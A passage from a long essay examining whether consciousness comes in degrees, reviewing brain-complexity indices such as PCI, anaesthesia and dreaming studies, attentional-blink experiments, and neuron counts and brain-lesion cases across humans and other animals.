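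The intermediate scores matter most for the graded view. Under light propofol sedation, six volunteers responded only to a loud or repeated call of their name, or to a mild shake, and each had a PCI score between their own waking and anaesthetised scores. Casali takes this as evidence that PCI detects graded changes in the level of consciousness.

That may be right, but there are at least two other possible explanations for the data. A PCI score averages over several minutes of pulses, so someone who drifted in and out of consciousness could get an intermediate score without being in an intermediate state. The drowsy volunteers may also have been fully conscious of very little, as Bayne and colleagues would expect. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would need a score and a matching report for each moment, but PCI requires too many pulses to produce moment-by-moment scores.

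### The cutoff of 0.31

Doctors would like to use the perturbational complexity index (PCI) on patients who can't report whether they are conscious. They first need to know which scores go with experience, and the only way to find out is to test people who can report theirs.

In *Stratification of unresponsive patients by an independently validated index of brain complexity*, Casarotto, Comanducci and colleagues (2016) measured the index in a benchmark group of 150 healthy volunteers and brain-injured patients who could communicate. The conscious conditions included ordinary wakefulness, as well as dreaming and ketamine anaesthesia, in which people have experiences while cut off from their surroundings. The unconscious conditions were deep sleep and anaesthesia with other drugs. A cutoff of 0.31 on the index separated the conscious conditions from the unconscious ones without error.

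The perfect result is a little less impressive than it sounds, because the team chose the cutoff to fit these same 150 people. But a cutoff that worked this well might not have existed, and most measures of brain activity give heavily overlapping values for conscious and unconscious people.

The team then applied the cutoff to 81 patients who could not communicate. Of the 38 in a minimally conscious state, 36 scored above it, a sensitivity of 94.7%. Nine of the 43 patients in a vegetative state, who showed no sign of awareness at the bedside, also scored above it. Casarotto and colleagues suggest that these nine may retain a capacity for consciousness that their behaviour doesn't show.

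A later test in Moscow gave similar figures. Sinitsyn, Poydasheva and colleagues (2020), in *Detecting the Potential for Consciousness in Unresponsive Patients*, used the same equipment and cutoff on 24 new patients, and the two researchers who analysed the recordings did not know the diagnoses. PCI was above 0.31 in 11 of 12 minimally conscious patients and in 4 of 11 unresponsive ones. The replication was not completely independent, since one of the analysts was Casarotto, but nobody had adjusted the cutoff to fit the new patients.

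Researchers cannot easily check whether the high-scoring unresponsive patients are conscious. The Moscow team could follow up only three of its four after six months. One had begun to show signs of awareness and two had not improved. Three patients are too few to settle the question, and even the one who improved may have been unconscious during the test. Low scores can also mislead, because pulses aimed at damaged tissue produce no response. Researchers therefore have to find healthy cortex to stimulate, and in half of the Moscow patients they managed to stimulate only one site.

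In *Dissociations between spontaneous EEG features and the Perturbational Complexity Index*, Casarotto, Hassan and colleagues report another advantage of using a pulse. The ordinary brain rhythms of minimally conscious patients varied widely and sometimes suggested unconsciousness, but PCI indicated a capacity for consciousness in every patient.

These results make PCI an excellent test of whether a person is conscious, but they give much less support to using it to measure how conscious someone is. The benchmark volunteers could say whether they had experienced anything, but they did not say how conscious they had been, and may not have been able to. The comparison among patients gives no stronger support. Doctors divide minimally conscious patients into those who show signs of understanding language and those who show only simpler behaviour, such as following a moving object with their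 eyes. Sinitsyn and colleagues found no significant difference in PCI between these groups, though with eight patients in one and four in the other, they could have detected only a large difference.

### Dreaming under ketamine

So far, nearly everyone with a high PCI has also been responsive, so PCI might track responsiveness rather than consciousness. Ketamine can help separate the two because, at anaesthetic doses, it leaves people as unresponsive as other anaesthetics do, but they often wake up describing elaborate dreams.

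Sarasso, Boly and colleagues (2015), in *Consciousness and Complexity during Unresponsiveness Induced by Propofol, Xenon, and Ketamine*, gave 18 volunteers propofol, xenon or ketamine, with six people receiving each drug. Average PCI was 0.24 under propofol and 0.17 under xenon. Under ketamine it was 0.44, close to the 0.48 that the same people had scored awake. PCI was low under propofol because the response to the pulse stayed where it started, and low under xenon because a large uniform wave spread out from the coil.

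When they woke, all six people in the ketamine group described long, vivid dreams with a story and strong emotions, none of them about the room they were lying in. None of the other twelve recalled an experience, though one person who had received xenon had the impression that they had felt something just before waking.

This is probably the best single piece of evidence that PCI tracks experience and not behaviour. As Sarasso and colleagues acknowledge, it depends on memory, because a person who dreamt under propofol and forgot the dream would give the same report as a person who felt nothing. They think it unlikely that all twelve forgot, but a drug that disrupts complex brain activity might also disrupt memory formation, which could make everyone forget. The ketamine reports are harder to dismiss, unless people invented their dreams as they woke up.

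Berjaga-Buisan, Monti and colleagues (2026), in *Thermodynamics of consciousness*, compared PCI with a quantity from physics. When a system is at equilibrium, like a cup of tea that has cooled to room temperature, its small random movements are enough to predict how it will react to a nudge. This prediction fails for a living brain, because it constantly uses energy and is far from equilibrium. The team fitted a mathematical model to each brain's spontaneous activity and calculated how badly the prediction failed.

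They did this for eight mice at three depths of anaesthesia, 15 healthy volunteers awake and under xenon, propofol or ketamine, and 17 patients with disorders of consciousness. In all three groups, the prediction was further off when PCI was higher. Both measures stayed high under ketamine and dropped under xenon and propofol. PCI correctly separated all the patients who showed signs of awareness from those who showed none, and the new measure did almost as well.

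The agreement suggests that PCI reflects something general about how an active brain works, rather than a quirk of magnetic pulses or Lempel-Ziv compression. It adds less to the evidence about PCI itself, because the PCI scores came from earlier studies, so the ketamine result in particular is not a new replication.

The mouse results pose a problem for the graded view. PCI fell steadily from the lightest anaesthesia to the deepest, but none of the mice was awake. If PCI measures how conscious an animal is, then either the lightly anaesthetised mice were still somewhat conscious or the deeply anaesthetised ones were more unconscious than the rest, and it is unclear what being "more unconscious" would mean. Similarly, human volunteers under propofol had a higher average score than those under xenon, but nobody concludes that they were slightly more conscious. It seems more likely that, below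 the cutoff, PCI measures how far a drug has disrupted the cortex, which can continue to change after experience has stopped.

### Complexity without a pulse

Measuring PCI requires a magnetic stimulator, a cap of electrodes and several hours, so researchers have tried applying Lempel-Ziv compression directly to the brain's spontaneous activity. They turn each electrode's signal into zeros and ones, for example by marking the moments when it is unusually strong, and count the phrases in the resulting sequence.

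In *Spatiotemporal brain complexity quantifies consciousness outside of perturbation paradigms*, Breyton, Fousek and colleagues (2025) first simulated a brain of 84 connected regions. The regions acted almost independently when the connections were weak and locked into a fixed pattern when they were strong. A simulated pulse produced a complex response only at intermediate strengths, where the spontaneous activity also kept shifting between patterns. The team called this property fluidity.

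They then tested real recordings from 15 people, five given propofol, five xenon and five ketamine. Fluidity separated waking from anaesthesia in everyone given propofol or xenon. Lempel-Ziv complexity did so in all five people given propofol but in only three of the five given xenon. Ketamine gave inconsistent results, and one person's brain was more fluid under the drug than awake. Breyton and colleagues assume that consciousness is a continuum, so their results can't be evidence for that.

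Spontaneous complexity also falls in other mammals. In cats, it is lowest in deep sleep and about the same in REM sleep as in wakefulness. This fits the human pattern, if cats dream in REM sleep as people do.

In 2017 Michael Schartner and colleagues reported that the psychedelics LSD and psilocybin, as well as low doses of ketamine, raised the Lempel-Ziv complexity of the brain's magnetic signals above its normal waking level. Cofré and Destexhe (2025), in *Entropy and Complexity Tools Across Scales in Neuroscience*, connect this finding with the proposal that states of consciousness correspond to levels of entropy, or disorder, in brain activity.

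If complexity measured the degree of consciousness, a person on LSD would be more conscious than a sober one, and some users would agree. But the higher complexity might instead reflect more changeable or less predictable experience, which is a difference in what a person is conscious of. PCI doesn't clearly support the idea that drugs can raise consciousness above its normal waking level. When ten volunteers took ketamine at doses too low to make them unresponsive, their spontaneous brain activity became more diverse, but the complexity of their response to a pulse did not increase. The two measures therefore give different results for ketamine, although their results match for sleep and propofol.

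### Fetuses and infants

The human brain grows enormously between mid-pregnancy and childhood. If consciousness increases with neural complexity and these measures capture that complexity, scores should rise throughout this period.

Sensitive detectors around the mother's abdomen can pick up the faint magnetic fields of the fetal brain. In the 2024 article *Sex differences in prenatal development of neural complexity in the human brain*, Joel Frohlich and colleagues used magnetic recordings to analyse how the brains of fetuses and newborns responded to sequences of tones. They found that the complexity of the signals fell with age, and fell faster in males.

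If the measure tracked consciousness, this result would mean that a fetus becomes less conscious as it approaches birth, and that boys do so faster than girls, which hardly anyone would accept. A better explanation is that an immature brain's responses to sound are disorganised, which makes them hard to compress, and that they become more orderly as its circuits form. Noise could also play a part. Cofré and Destexhe warn that noise can raise measures of entropy without any change in the brain, and it is especially likely to obscure the weak signal from a small fetus.

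After birth the trend seems to reverse. In 2009 Sarah Lippé, Natasa Kovacevic and Anthony McIntosh reported that the complexity of children's electrical brain responses to sights and sounds rose between one month and five years of age. They used a different measure, based on irregularity over several timescales, so their results can't be combined with the fetal ones into a single curve.

Growing up is the closest thing in one human life to the change from a simple nervous system to a complex one, but some measures of brain complexity rise during it while others fall. Developmental data therefore can't yet support the claim that consciousness rises with complexity. They don't refute it either, because Lempel-Ziv complexity may fall even while activity that is both varied and coordinated increases.

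### Words that people see or miss

In other experiments, researchers study how people who are awake become conscious of a single sight or sound. Global workspace theory holds that a stimulus either triggers ignition or fades. If so, people should rarely partly see something.

In 2004 Claire Sergent and Stanislas Dehaene used the attentional blink to test whether awareness comes in degrees. When two targets appear in a rapid stream of images, people who are attending to the first often miss the second if it comes within about half a second. Participants looked for a word as the second target, then rated its visibility by moving a cursor along a scale from not seen to fully visible. They could stop anywhere on the scale but mostly chose one end or the other. During the blink, they rated a word either about as visible as a word outside it or not visible at all.

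When Sergent and Dehaene made words harder to see by a different method, showing them briefly and covering them with other images, participants did use the intermediate positions on the scale. This suggests that a general dislike of the middle of a scale doesn't explain why participants avoided it with the first method.

Morten Overgaard and his colleagues reached the opposite conclusion. Overgaard and Thomas Ramsøy had developed the Perceptual Awareness Scale by asking participants to describe what they saw and sort their descriptions into categories of their own. The participants settled on four: no experience, a brief glimpse, an almost clear experience and a clear experience. In a 2006 article, *Is conscious perception gradual or dichotomous?*, Overgaard's team reported that people who used this scale in a visual task regularly chose the two middle categories.

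The results differ partly because the scales differ. Someone who has glimpsed something knows what "a brief glimpse" means, but may not know whether to mark it a third or two thirds of the way along an unlabelled line. Only the ends of the line have a clear meaning, so people may favour them. A scale with four labels has the opposite fault, because it suggests to participants that there are four kinds of experience to report.

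Changing the measure can also change the result of the attentional blink experiment. In 2011 Sander Nieuwenhuis and Roy de Kleijn repeated it with variations, and the all-or-none pattern disappeared. In one variation, participants bet money on their answers instead of rating visibility.

The task also affects how gradually visibility rises. In 2013, Bert Windey, Wim Gevers and Axel Cleeremans showed people the same coloured digits but asked some about the colour and others whether the number was larger or smaller than five. As the digits stayed on the screen longer, visibility rose gradually for people judging colour and more abruptly for people judging number. This makes sense, because it is easier to see a patch as vaguely reddish than to see a digit as vaguely larger than five. Sergent and Dehaene used words, which are more like numbers than colours in this respect.

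Later work suggests that the same brain can produce both all-or-none and graded perception. In *Two faces of perceptual awareness during the attentional blink* (2022), Aytaç Karabay and colleagues had people reproduce a target on a continuous scale, rather than rate how visible it was, and measured the size of their errors. A person who saw nothing should guess at random, while one who partly saw the target should be roughly right. When attention covered a single location, people either knew the target or guessed. When the first target had made them spread their attention over more than one location, they retained a blurred version of the second.

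In 2021 Sergent and colleagues recorded brain activity while people listened to speech sounds played at different volumes in background noise. The brain's early response grew steadily with the volume. From about a quarter of a second onwards, the response to sounds near the limit of hearing was either strong or nearly absent, with little in between. This happened even when people listened without a task. The result is good evidence that something in the brain behaves like ignition, but less clear evidence that experience does, because people might already experience the sound during the early, graded response. The later response might determine only what they can report and remember.

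The P300, an electrical wave about a third of a second after a stimulus, has proved an unreliable sign of awareness. It accompanies awareness of the second target in the attentional blink, but according to *Illuminating consciousness*, researchers have also recorded it in patients in a coma. Smith (2026), in *Mapping the structure of neural states associated with conscious experience*, reviews experiments that infer what people see from signs such as eye movements, without asking them. In those experiments, activity at the back of the cortex tends to follow what a person sees, while frontal activity has more to do with the task and with introspection. If that is right, part of the sharpness in earlier results may come from deciding what to report.

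These experiments don't settle whether a person as a whole can be more or less conscious. They do count against the claim that experience of a particular thing is always all or nothing, since participants repeatedly report glimpses when the scale includes that option. The results also depend heavily on how researchers question participants, which is a concern for measuring degrees of consciousness in animals that can't describe their experience.

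### From one brain to many species

PCI distinguishes a person's waking brain from the same brain in deep sleep. Ranking a mouse, a crow and a human by PCI also requires that a difference in score between two brains corresponds to a difference in consciousness.

Complexity could be related to consciousness in the way that pulse is related to exertion. Within each animal, pulse is a good guide to exertion, but its normal range depends on the kind of animal. A resting mouse's heart beats several hundred times a minute, even though the mouse is not exerting itself more than a sprinter.

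Healthy waking scores in Casali's data run from 0.44 to 0.67. Some of that spread is measurement variation, but even if all of it came from stable differences between people, nobody would conclude that the highest scorer was about 50% more conscious than the lowest. If differences of this size don't reflect degrees of consciousness among awake humans, it is hard to see why they would between an awake human and an awake cat.

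The normalising step creates a further difficulty because it compares each grid with a random grid of the same size, which removes the effect of how many locations the researcher recorded. A mouse and a human could both score 0.5, although the human brain has about a thousand times as many neurons. Advocates of the graded view who think that larger brains are more conscious therefore cannot use PCI to measure that difference. Leaving out the step would not help, because the number of phrases would then depend largely on how many electrodes the researcher used and how finely she divided the brain.

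Researchers also measure PCI differently in different animals. Berjaga-Buisan and colleagues calculated it from the firing of neurons near implanted electrodes in mice, and from scalp recordings in humans. They advise caution in comparing values of their own new measure across species or recording methods. Cofré and Destexhe add that even small differences in how researchers filter a signal or set a threshold can lead to different conclusions. The cutoff of 0.31 therefore has no established meaning for mice.

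Researchers would have to redesign the procedure from scratch for many animals. Magnetic stimulation mainly reaches the outer surface of the human brain. Ziemann, Bai and colleagues (2026) explain in *Clinical utility and prospective of TMS–EEG* that the electric field weakens rapidly with depth and approaches zero at the centre of the head. The method suits humans because their cortex lies just under the skull. An octopus has much of its nervous system in its arms, and a bee's whole brain is smaller than the patch of human cortex that one pulse excites. Researchers could use implanted electrodes instead, but they would have to decide which part of the animal to stimulate, and so assume something about where its experience arises, if it has any.

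These measures are still useful within a single species. If a fish's brain gave complex responses by day and simple ones at night or under anaesthetic, as a mammal's does, that would be a reason to think fish and mammals share whatever PCI detects. It would make consciousness in fish somewhat more likely, but it would not rank fish against other living things.

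## Brain size, neuron numbers and missing brain parts

Anatomy seems better than brain activity for comparing species, because researchers can count neurons the same way in a crocodile and a person. Irwin bases much of his case for the graded view on two trends among vertebrates. Neuron numbers rise from tens of millions in cold-blooded vertebrates to hundreds of millions in most mammals and billions in most primates. The circuits linking the forebrain and thalamus also become more elaborate from amphibians through reptiles to mammals and birds.

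Irwin thinks every vertebrate can have sensations and feelings, and that these become more detailed as the number of neurons in the neocortex increases. Only mammals have a neocortex, the layered outer sheet of the brain, so applying the idea to a crow requires deciding which part of its brain to count instead.

Both trends support the graded view only if the added neurons make a difference to experience. Many of them may not.

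### Counting neurons

Nobody can count billions of cells one at a time. In 2005 Suzana Herculano-Houzel and Roberto Lent published a shortcut, the isotropic fractionator, which turns a brain into an even soup and counts small samples of it. Avelino-de-Souza, Patzke and colleagues (2025), in *Cellular Composition of the Brain of a Northern Minke Whale*, used it as follows:

1. They separated the right half of the brain into its main parts and cut these into blocks, 148 of them from the cortex alone.
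2. They ground each block in detergent, which breaks cells open but leaves their nuclei whole. Since nearly every cell has one nucleus, counting nuclei is as good as counting cells.
3. They dyed the nuclei, shook the liquid until they were evenly spread, and counted them in four tiny samples under a microscope. Multiplying by the volume of liquid gave the number of cells.
4. They added an antibody that sticks to a protein found in the nuclei of most neurons, and checked at least 500 nuclei to see what share carried it.

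If a block gave 50 millilitres of liquid with 4 million nuclei per millilitre, it had 200 million cells. If 10% of the nuclei carried the antibody, 20 million of those cells were neurons.

Before this method existed, most researchers sliced the brain, counted neurons in small windows on a few slices and scaled up. A 2007 study of minke whales used this approach to estimate 12.8 billion neurons in the cortex, based on counts of at most 215 neurons per brain. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues found 3.2 billion. The two studies' estimates are roughly the same for the other cells in the cortex, which are far more common than neurons, as one would expect if the earlier team had sampled too few places. The new figure comes from a single whale, but individual variation is unlikely to explain a fourfold gap.

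The method used to estimate neuron numbers can change how species rank. Counts from brain slices put pilot whales at more than 37 billion cortical neurons, over twice the usual estimate for humans, while Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues predict about 3 billion.

The human neuron count is also less certain than the standard figure of 86 billion suggests. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, points out that this figure comes from four men's brains. The same method gave 62 to 72 billion for five women, who were older than the men. Goriely finds no convincing explanation for the difference and concludes that the data support only a range of about 61 to 99 billion.

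### Where the ranking changes

The table below gives current counts for nine animals. The macaw figures come from a 2016 study by Seweryn Olkowicz and colleagues. The elephant figures come from *The elephant brain in numbers* (Herculano-Houzel, Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues, 2014), the fly's from *The number of neurons in Drosophila and mosquito brains* (Raji and Potter, 2021), and the bee's total from the review *Arthropod spatial cognition*. The last column gives neuron counts for the cortex in mammals and for the pallium, the corresponding upper part of the forebrain, in the macaw. For the octopus and the insects it gives counts for the main learning centres, which are only a loose match.

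| Animal | All neurons | Cortex or nearest counterpart |
|---|---|---|
| African elephant | 257 billion | 5.6 billion |
| Human | about 86 billion | about 16 billion |
| Minke whale | 57 billion | 3.2 billion |
| Rhesus macaque | 6.4 billion | 1.7 billion |
| Blue-and-yellow macaw | 3.1 billion | 1.9 billion |
| Octopus (including arms) | 500 million | about 25 million |
| Honeybee worker | 810,000 | about 340,000 |
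| Fruit fly | 199,000 | about 5,000 |
| *C. elegans* | 302 | none |

An elephant's brain has three times as many neurons as a person's, but only about a third as many in the cortex. Estimates for the human cortex vary. *The uniqueness of the human brain* reviews three studies whose averages range from 10.2 to 21 billion neurons, but even the lowest individual count, 7.2 billion, is higher than the elephant's.

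The macaque has about twice as many neurons as the macaw overall, but slightly fewer in its cortex than the macaw has in the corresponding part of its brain.

The elephant has 97.5% of its neurons in the cerebellum, a densely packed structure at the back of the brain that helps coordinate movement. *Larger brains and relatively smaller cerebella in Asian elephants* tentatively links the cerebellum's great size to the trunk, which contains about 90,000 separate bundles of muscle. If so, many of the elephant's extra neurons may help control its trunk.

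The rank of the octopus depends on which of its neurons are counted. *Where Is It Like to Be an Octopus?* puts three-fifths of its 500 million neurons in the arms, only 45 to 50 million in the central brain, and the rest in the lobes that process vision. A golden hamster has 84 million neurons in its brain, so the octopus ranks far above it if all neurons count but below it if only those in the central brain do. Choosing between these counts requires knowing whether the arms contribute to what the octopus feels.

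Insect neurons are also hard to count. Raji and Potter found about 199,000 neurons in the fruit fly's brain alone. Berg, Beckett and colleagues (2025), in *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome*, traced the neurons of one male fly through electron microscope images and found 166,691 in the brain and nerve cord together. Some tiny wasps are even harder to rank because most of their neurons lose their nuclei. In one species, only 215 brain neurons keep their nuclei, so a method that counts nuclei would rank this wasp below a worm, even though it flies, mates and searches for hosts.

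### A rise in four steps

Kverková, Marhounová and colleagues (2022), in *The evolution of brain neuron numbers in amniotes*, compiled neuron counts for 251 species of mammals, birds and reptiles. Mammals and birds have about 20 times as many neurons as reptiles of the same size. The goldcrest, a 4.5-gram bird, has about twice as many as a 90-kilogram Nile crocodile.

These results confirm the broad trend Irwin describes, but they don't show a steady increase. Kverková and colleagues found only four major changes in how neuron numbers relate to size in over 300 million years. They occurred in the ancestors of mammals, of birds, of a large group of land birds that includes parrots and crows, and of monkeys and apes. As a result, living species fall into a few clusters instead of spreading evenly along a line. Each change may have taken many generations, so the finding is compatible with gradual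 evolution.

The location of the extra neurons is a bigger difficulty. For their body size, mammals have about 9 times as many neurons as reptiles in the forebrain region that includes the cortex, but 69 times as many in the cerebellum. In birds the figures are 17 and 45. Much of the increase is therefore in the cerebellum, which people seem able to lose without losing consciousness.

### Living without a cerebellum

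The human cerebellum holds 69 billion of the brain's 86 billion neurons, according to Tononi and Koch. People who lose most of it to a stroke or injury slur their speech and walk unsteadily, but they do not complain that their consciousness has disappeared or weakened.

A few people are born without a cerebellum. In 2014 Feng Yu and colleagues described a 24-year-old woman in China who went to hospital with dizziness and nausea. A scan showed fluid where her cerebellum should have been. She had not walked until she was seven and still walked unsteadily, and she had a mild intellectual impairment. But she could tell doctors how she felt, and she was married with a daughter.

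A woman born without a cerebellum has never experienced life with one, so she might not notice a uniform loss of feeling. Adults who lose theirs are better evidence because they can compare their experience before and after. Together, these cases are close to decisive against the idea that the total number of neurons sets the degree of consciousness. If it did, losing the cerebellum, which holds four-fifths of the brain's neurons, would make a drastic difference.

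An advocate of the graded view can answer that only some neurons matter for consciousness, with those in the cortex the obvious candidates. Integrated information theory supports this answer because it gives the cerebellum a low score. Researchers can test the answer by studying people who live with half a cortex.

### Half a cortex

Surgeons sometimes treat severe childhood epilepsy by removing one hemisphere of the brain, or by cutting its connections and leaving it in place. The second operation, called hemispherotomy, causes fewer complications. Patients usually have some weakness on one side of the body, but they can describe their thoughts and feelings, and many lead satisfying lives.

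If consciousness rose in proportion to the number of cortical neurons, these patients would be roughly half as conscious as other people, and nothing they report suggests this. The evidence is limited because surgeons operate on hemispheres that are already diseased, and a young brain can reorganise itself. The Wada test partly avoids both problems. Before surgery, doctors anaesthetise one hemisphere for a few minutes to find out what it does, and the patient can usually remain conscious. One hemisphere therefore seems to be enough for consciousness, though the second may still add to its degree.

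Hemispherotomy also leaves a large piece of living cortex cut off from the senses and the muscles. It keeps its blood supply but can't respond to questions. Earlier brain scans had shown that its regions still worked together in familiar networks, and some researchers wondered whether it was an "island of awareness", perhaps dreaming on its own. Such networks can also persist under anaesthesia and in coma, so the scans couldn't show whether the isolated cortex was aware.

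Colombo, Favaro and colleagues (2025), in *Hemispherotomy leads to persistent sleep-like slow waves in the isolated cortex*, examined electrical recordings from ten children before and after surgery. Surgeons disconnected a whole hemisphere in seven of them and a large part of one in the other three. The children were awake for all the recordings, and those after surgery were made between about seven months and three years later.

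The team measured how strongly slow rhythms dominated fast ones, which is a good guide to whether a person is awake, in deep sleep or under anaesthetic. They compared the results with recordings from 44 healthy children who fell asleep during a daytime clinic visit. Before surgery, the diseased cortex scored between wakefulness and light sleep. After surgery disconnected it, its average score was between the second and third stages of non-REM sleep, the third being the deepest. The other half of the brain still looked awake.

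Colombo and colleagues conclude that the isolated cortex probably has little or no awareness. They are cautious because people sometimes report dreams from deep sleep, and people with a genetic condition called Angelman syndrome have large slow waves while awake. The isolated cortex also had smaller, longer slow waves than a sleeping brain, and it lacked the brief bursts of faster activity that the thalamus produces in normal sleep. For a stronger test, they suggest stimulating the isolated cortex with magnetic pulses, as researchers do to measure PCI.

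If their reading is right, it is strong evidence against ranking animals' consciousness by their number of cortical neurons. Half of a healthy human cortex has about 8 billion neurons, more than an elephant's whole cortex. The disconnected halves were damaged and may have had far fewer, but a large amount of cortex still appears to produce no experience when its activity is of the wrong kind. A high neuron count would then not be enough for consciousness, which agrees with the evidence from anaesthesia.

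### Children born with almost no cortex

In a rare condition called hydranencephaly, most of the cerebral hemispheres are missing at birth and fluid fills the space. The brain stem is usually intact. Doctors have often assumed that children with this condition are in a vegetative state.

The neuroscientist Björn Merker challenged this assumption in 2007. He had spent a week with several families on a trip to Disney World and watched their children, aged ten months to five years. The children were awake and alert for long periods. They smiled, laughed and fussed in response to what happened around them, and preferred familiar people. Some initiated simple actions, such as using a switch to turn on a favourite toy.

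Merker concluded that the upper brain stem, which includes the midbrain, can support a basic kind of consciousness without the cortex. In his account, this region combines information about an animal's needs, its surroundings and what its body can do, so that the animal can choose its next action. He thought the cortex supplies much of the detail that people experience.

Merker's critics reply that these children might smile and turn towards a voice automatically, and that loving parents may see more in these responses than is there. They also point out that most of the children have some remaining cortex, which might be responsible. Merker answered that this cortex is often at the back of the brain, where the cortex processes vision, yet the children tend to hear better than they see. That makes it unlikely that the remaining cortex explains everything, but it doesn't show that the children's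 responses are conscious.

Another objection is that a brain that develops without a cortex may use its lower regions in unusual ways, whereas adults who suffer widespread damage to the cortex often show no sign of awareness. Merker's observations might therefore be weak evidence of what the midbrain does in most people. In one of the published commentaries, Anton Coenen accepted consciousness without a cortex for the sake of discussion and asked what kind it would be.

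It is reasonable to treat these children as able to feel, because wrongly assuming that they can't would risk serious harm. Their behaviour is much weaker evidence about where consciousness arises. Perera Molligoda Arachchige and colleagues similarly argue that evidence from brain damage in general limits what theories can plausibly claim but does not decide between them.

Both readings complicate ranking animals' consciousness by their number of cortical neurons. If the children have feelings, then an animal can be conscious without a cortex, and the number of cortical neurons measures at most how detailed its experience is. If they don't, then alertness, preferences and apparent pleasure can all occur without experience, and researchers should be more cautious about inferring experience from the same signs in animals.

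### The insect brain as a midbrain

In 2016, the biologist Andrew Barron and the philosopher Colin Klein extended Merker's idea to insects. They argued that the vertebrate midbrain supports experience because it builds a single working model of the animal's moving body in its surroundings, weighted by the animal's current needs. They concluded that insects probably have experience too, because the insect brain does the same job with different structures.

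An important part of their case is the central complex, a group of structures in the middle of the insect brain that tracks which way the insect is facing and helps steer it. When a jewel wasp stings a cockroach in the head, the venom disrupts this region and others near it. The cockroach can still walk if the wasp pulls it along by an antenna, but it rarely starts walking by itself.

Barron and Klein did not extend the argument to *C. elegans* or jellyfish, although both have neurons. They excluded *C. elegans* because its behavior when hungry suggests that it lacks a model of its surroundings. It moves around more but does not head for a remembered place, whereas a hungry ant or bee returns to where it found food before.

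Brian Key and two colleagues rejected the first step because they think feeling depends on structures like those of the cortex. The insect physiologist Shelley Adamo asked in the title of her reply whether Barron and Klein had explained consciousness or redefined it. Her question is hard to dismiss, because a robot vacuum cleaner combines its position, its battery level and the obstacles around it to decide where to go, and few people think it feels anything. Barron and Klein could answer that an insect's model is far richer, but they would then have to say how rich a model must be to produce feeling.

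The argument depends on Merker's account of the midbrain, which is disputed. But it does show why having few neurons is weak evidence against insect experience. If experience depends on the brain doing a certain job, a bee may do that job with fewer than a million neurons. Tononi and Koch note that the bee's circuits are up to ten times as dense as those of the neocortex. They also ask whether the bee's central complex is more like the human cortex or the cerebellum, which nobody knows.

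Even if Barron and Klein are right, they have given a reason to think that insects are conscious but no way to measure how conscious they are. An ant's model of its world could be complete even if that world is small.

### Seven features of a conscious brain

The neurobiologists Feinberg and Mallatt use a checklist instead of a single structure. Irwin, who calls theirs the most detailed analysis of the question, lists seven features that they take as signs of sensory consciousness:

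- a large number of neurons;
- at least three relays between the sense organs and the region that prepares movement;
- maps, in which neighbouring neurons handle neighbouring parts of the body or the scene;
- signals that travel in both directions between levels;
- places where information from several senses meets;
- a definite site for memory;
- a mechanism for selective attention.

They add five behavioural signs of emotional feeling in animals, such as showing frustration when an expected reward doesn't come or giving themselves painkillers.

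On this basis they include all vertebrates, the octopus and its relatives, and some arthropods, especially among insects and crustaceans. *C. elegans* fails the first item on the list. The list therefore includes far more animals than requiring a cortex would, but far fewer than the view that all living things are conscious.

An octopus would fail one of the seven tests if its brain had no body maps. *Cephalopod Behavior* explains that researchers had long found almost no such maps in cephalopods, though a more recent study found an orderly map in squid that links the optic lobes to a region involved in movement. Hardly anyone would change their mind about octopuses because they failed this test, which suggests that people don't treat every test as necessary.

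Other researchers use different criteria and reach different conclusions. *Designing Brains for Pain* argues that feeling pain requires networks that predict the results of the brain's own processing, finds no such networks in molluscs, and concludes that no mollusc, including the octopus, can feel pain. Gusev, Sarapultsev and Komelkova (2025), in *Evolutionary Trajectories of Consciousness*, build on Feinberg and Mallatt's work but add requirements, including working memory and the ability to model causes. These researchers mostly agree about octopus anatomy but disagree about which parts of it matter.

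Feinberg and Mallatt's list looks more reliable than any single number because it requires several independent features together. But it tests only whether an animal is conscious. Ranking species by the number of items they have would assume that a site for memory adds as much consciousness as a third relay, and no experiment supports that.

### More neurons and stronger feelings

Some people who compare welfare across species have proposed using neuron counts to estimate how much each animal's interests should weigh. In a 2022 critique published by Rethink Priorities, a research organisation that works partly on animal welfare, Adam Shriver found no good evidence for the assumption that animals with more neurons have more intense experiences. He thought neuron counts might still have a place among several other measures.

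Besides making a feeling stronger, extra neurons can help an animal distinguish more smells, store more memories or, in an elephant, control its trunk. A person with more neurons for processing pain might locate a burn more precisely without suffering more from it.

Studies of people do not show a simple pattern either. In 2012, Nathalie Erpelding and colleagues reported that people who were more sensitive to painful heat had thicker cortex in certain areas. In 2014, Nichole Emerson and colleagues found that more sensitive people had less grey matter in several areas. These opposite results suggest that more tissue does not reliably mean stronger pain, although the evidence is only indirect because neither team counted neurons.

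Differences within a species make the same assumption look odd. Barrett and Godfrey (2026), in *Sex- and Male-Morph-Specific Variation in Brain Mass and Cell Number Scaling*, counted brain cells, including cells other than neurons, in a solitary desert bee. Females averaged 1.44 million and males 0.89 million. In the central brain, which excludes the lobes that process vision, females had twice as many cells as males. Few people would conclude that female bees feel twice as much as males.

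The same number of neurons may also process very different amounts of information in a whale and a monkey. Avelino-de-Souza and colleagues report that cortical neurons have shorter, less branched input fibres in the minke whale than in the giraffe, which probably limits how much information each whale neuron can receive. The whale's neurons may also spend much of their energy producing heat, which would be useful in cold water.

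Researchers know from patients' reports that people can lose the cerebellum and stay conscious. Without such an independent measure of experience, anatomy can't show which neurons matter for consciousness. Similar anatomy can still make it more likely that another animal feels something. A monkey's brain resembles a human brain in so many respects that it would be surprising if only the human brain supported feeling. This argument is weaker for a macaw and much weaker for a bee, because their brains have less in common with ours. Ranking animals by their resemblance to humans therefore makes it easy to mistake weaker evidence of consciousness for a lower degree of consciousness.

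Humans rank above elephants by number of cortical neurons but below them by total neurons. Herculano-Houzel and colleagues have a legitimate reason to prefer the cortical count, since they are trying to explain differences in cognitive ability, which experiments can measure separately. Someone ranking animals by consciousness has no separate measurement to check against. If they choose the cortical count only because it puts humans first, they are assuming that humans are the most conscious animals, and the ranking can't be evidence for that.

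## What animal behaviour shows

To rank animals by consciousness without assuming that it tracks brain complexity, researchers would need a measure that doesn't come from anatomy. Behaviour is the obvious candidate, since people judge one another's feelings mostly by words and actions. Animals can't describe their experience, so researchers look for markers, which are behaviours or brain features that count as evidence of consciousness.

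### How a marker works

Researchers can choose a behavioural marker of consciousness in two ways. One is to find something people do only when conscious of a stimulus, and test whether an animal does it too. The other is to look for behaviour that would be hard to explain if the animal felt nothing.

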